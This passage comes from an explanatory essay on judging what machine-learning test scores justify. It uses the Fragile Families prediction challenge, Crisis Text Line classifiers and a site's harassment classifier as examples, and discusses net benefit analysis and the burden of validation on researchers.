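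The table covers only one condition for each claim, and a full argument would cover them all. The panel's 300 comments also came from the original test set, where 30% were labeled harassment, so the 80% figure may not hold for the site's ordinary comments. If the owner wants to drop "test" from the third sentence, the panel will have to read a sample of ordinary comments too.

### A low score on life outcomes

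People can also read too much into a bad score. The contest that Garip discussed, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, invited researchers to predict at least one of six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades, material hardship in the household, and whether a parent had been laid off. The data came from a survey that had interviewed more than 4,200 families six times over 15 years. The organisers tested 160 models on answers that had not yet been published.

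The measure compares a model's errors with those of a program that always predicts the average in the training data:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a teenager's actual outcome, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and ȳ the training average. A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. For grades, the squared errors were 19% smaller than those from guessing the average, but the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was only 10% smaller.

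Freiesleben and Zezulka go through the five inferences to see whether the models' poor performance shows that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The generalisation inference is sound, because the contestants could not have seen the test data. It is less clear which model was best, since the winner for grades changed more than half the time when researchers repeatedly resampled the test data. But the ranking hardly matters here, because all the models did poorly.

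The evidence for extrapolation is mixed. Many studies of other outcomes have also found low predictability, but one study of Americans in their 40s predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53. These teenagers may also not represent people in general, because the survey concentrated on poorer urban families, whose lives tend to be less stable, and because 15 is a volatile age.

The fourth inference is the weakest. The 160 models were of many kinds, so a better algorithm alone would probably not have changed the result much. But the survey had recorded 12,942 features for only 4,242 families, and the organisers had to divide these families between training and testing. With so few families for so many features, a model can easily miss real patterns or find false ones. A larger study might have produced better predictions from the same questions.

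The survey may also have left out relevant questions. Suppose that study habits account for half of the variation in grades, help outside the home accounts for the other half, and the two are unrelated. If the survey records only study habits, no model can score above 0.5, however many teams compete. If it records both, a perfect score becomes possible, although nothing about the teenagers has changed. A low score therefore shows how well an outcome can be predicted from particular data, and the outcome may be more predictable from other data.

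Freiesleben and Zezulka cite interviews that Lundberg and colleagues held with 40 of the young people and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some errors arose because the survey had measured something too coarsely or recorded it wrongly. Others came from things the survey did not cover, such as the strong network of people outside her immediate family that helped one girl do better than predicted. A third group came from events after the survey. Only the third group supports the idea that some of the outcome was unpredictable at the time of the survey, and 40 families are too few to show how common each kind of error is.

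Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, especially for young and marginalised people. This is still a useful warning to a government that wants to allocate help by algorithm. It also leaves a reason to seek better data, which people might give up on if they took a contest as proof that nothing would work.

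A model with a low R² can still make useful predictions. For example, a model might correctly assign a 30% risk of leaving school early to 200 teenagers and a 5% risk to another 800. Its R² would be only 0.11, but the 200 would include 60 of the 100 teenagers who leave early. A school with 200 places in a support programme might find that list useful, provided that the programme helps the people on it.

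### Crisis counselling

Few teams test a text classifier in as many ways as psychologists test a questionnaire. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, treats this as a double standard and offers two studies as a model for fuller validation. The studies used anonymised conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit whose trained volunteers counsel people by text message.

In the first study, classifiers had to recognise 13 issues, such as self-harm, bullying and eating problems. The counsellors provided the labels by recording each conversation's issues immediately after it ended. For each issue there were 4,000 conversations for training and 600 for testing, half with the issue and half without.

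A classifier can score well on these conversations without covering the whole construct. A classifier for eating problems can do well even if it doesn't recognise the word "anorexia", as long as few people in the test set use it. Low and colleagues therefore compiled a second test from words and phrases that clinicians had unanimously rated as highly typical of an issue, and counted how many each classifier detected. Four of their methods had the same average AUC on the ordinary test but very different results on this one.

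| Method tested by Low and colleagues | Average AUC on held-out conversations | Typical phrases detected, on average | Typical phrases detected for the worst issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% | 16% |
| General-purpose word lists | 0.82 | 77% | 40% |
| Gemma 7B, a small language model | 0.82 | 91% | 50% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |

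The perfect result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the method compares each part of a conversation with a list of typical phrases, and the phrases in the second test came from the same list. As with labels from a single firm, the test can't show what the source left out. A fairer test would use phrases from other clinicians, or from people who have been through such a crisis.

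The second test also counts only misses, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Gemma 2B, an even smaller model, detected 92% of the phrases but had an AUC of just 0.61 on real conversations, so both tests are necessary. Low and colleagues also tried two now old models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on public Reddit posts. Both models had an AUC of 0.91 and detected more than 90% of the phrases.

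The second study tested whether a classifier could predict that a conversation would end with a request for the emergency services because someone was at imminent risk of suicide. The test set contained 206 such conversations and 2,152 in which people expressed a desire to die but had no plan, means or timeframe. The classifier predicted the outcome about as well from the first three quarters of a conversation as from the whole, so a classifier might one day alert a supervisor earlier.

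This comparison is easier than the real decision, because it leaves out people between the two groups, such as someone who has a plan but agrees to stay safe. The label is also a supervisor's decision, which may differ from the person's actual danger. Mentions of lethal means were the strongest predictor, but counsellors ask about means as part of the assessment that leads to the decision, so the classifier may partly have learned the organisation's procedure.

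Low and colleagues say that a net benefit analysis could show whether the classifier is good enough to use, but they did not do one. Such an analysis counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Suppose a classifier finds 165 of the 206 emergencies and raises 430 false alarms. If a supervisor would accept nine false alarms to catch one emergency, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a case. The net benefit is 165 − 430/9, or about 117 cases, compared with zero for having no classifier. If one false alarm were as bad as one missed emergency, the net benefit would be 165 − 430 = −265, and the organisation would be better off without the classifier.

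How much weight to give false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if a supervisor only reads the conversation sooner, but it can do serious harm if the police go to someone's home. The same classifier, with the same held-out score, could therefore be worth using for the first purpose and not for the second.

Researchers could get stronger evidence that a text measure tracks a mental state by changing the state and checking whether the score changes too. Low and colleagues suggest randomly assigning people to a relaxing or an anxiety-inducing task and then asking them to write about how they feel. A valid measure of anxiety should give lower scores after the relaxing task. This method works for brief, mild states, but researchers could not ethically induce suicidal intent.

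### Does this ask too much of researchers?

Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that their method is demanding and that even stating the intended inference can be difficult. Low and colleagues list 11 groups of desirable properties, including fairness and reliability. They wrote their paper to promote testing for such properties, but their two studies mainly tested two of the groups, criterion and content validity. A small team with a deadline can hardly be expected to do more.

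The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who says only that a classifier matches a firm's labels needs little beyond the held-out test. The discussion site has already bought 10,000 labels, and its largest extra costs would be 300 panel verdicts and perhaps 400 labels from outside annotators. Each panel verdict would cost much more than an ordinary label, but the site could buy fewer if it accepted a wider margin of error. Researchers who use someone else's dataset face a harder task because they often can't find out how it was made. Freiesleben and Zezulka want the people who build benchmarks to document their choices and stay in contact with users, which would spare each new team from repeating the same work.

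Some researchers would reply that social claims are not their job, because they are experts in algorithms, they can't foresee every use of a general method, and society benefits when scientists are free to explore. Kou and colleagues answer that there is "a middle ground between doing it all and doing nothing at all". They also argue that outside pressure can improve research. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that included only very similar patients, and scientists then developed a second valid way of running trials that was closer to ordinary medical practice.

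Kou and colleagues think a researcher could not avoid the problem by deleting every sentence about social benefits, because reviewers and funders expect usefulness and would infer it anyway. They are right about a paper that calls its output "harassment" throughout, since using that word is itself a claim. But they also apply the argument to purely theoretical work, which goes too far, because a mathematician who proves a bound on a classifier's error can't be responsible for everything a funder might read into it. It seems fairer to ask for evidence from whoever makes the claim, whether a researcher, a university press office or a company selling the product.

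Validity arguments may also turn into paperwork. Kou and colleagues see this problem in existing ethics checklists and impact statements, which they consider shallow and loosely enforced. They would prefer researchers to diagram how each claim connects to its evidence, including field tests and user feedback. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmarks that includes defining the phenomenon and controlling for unrelated skills. Researchers could fill in either the diagram or the checklist after they have decided what to say. Kou and colleagues present no trial showing that their diagrams lead to better-supported claims.

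The site could make this less likely by writing down which findings would defeat the claim before it runs the checks, so that it can't explain them away later. It could also pay someone with no stake in the classifier to look for the weakest condition. Editors and customers can compare the first draft of the claim with the final one. If a team has filled in every box and "detects harassment" is still there word for word, they should ask which finding would have made the team change it.
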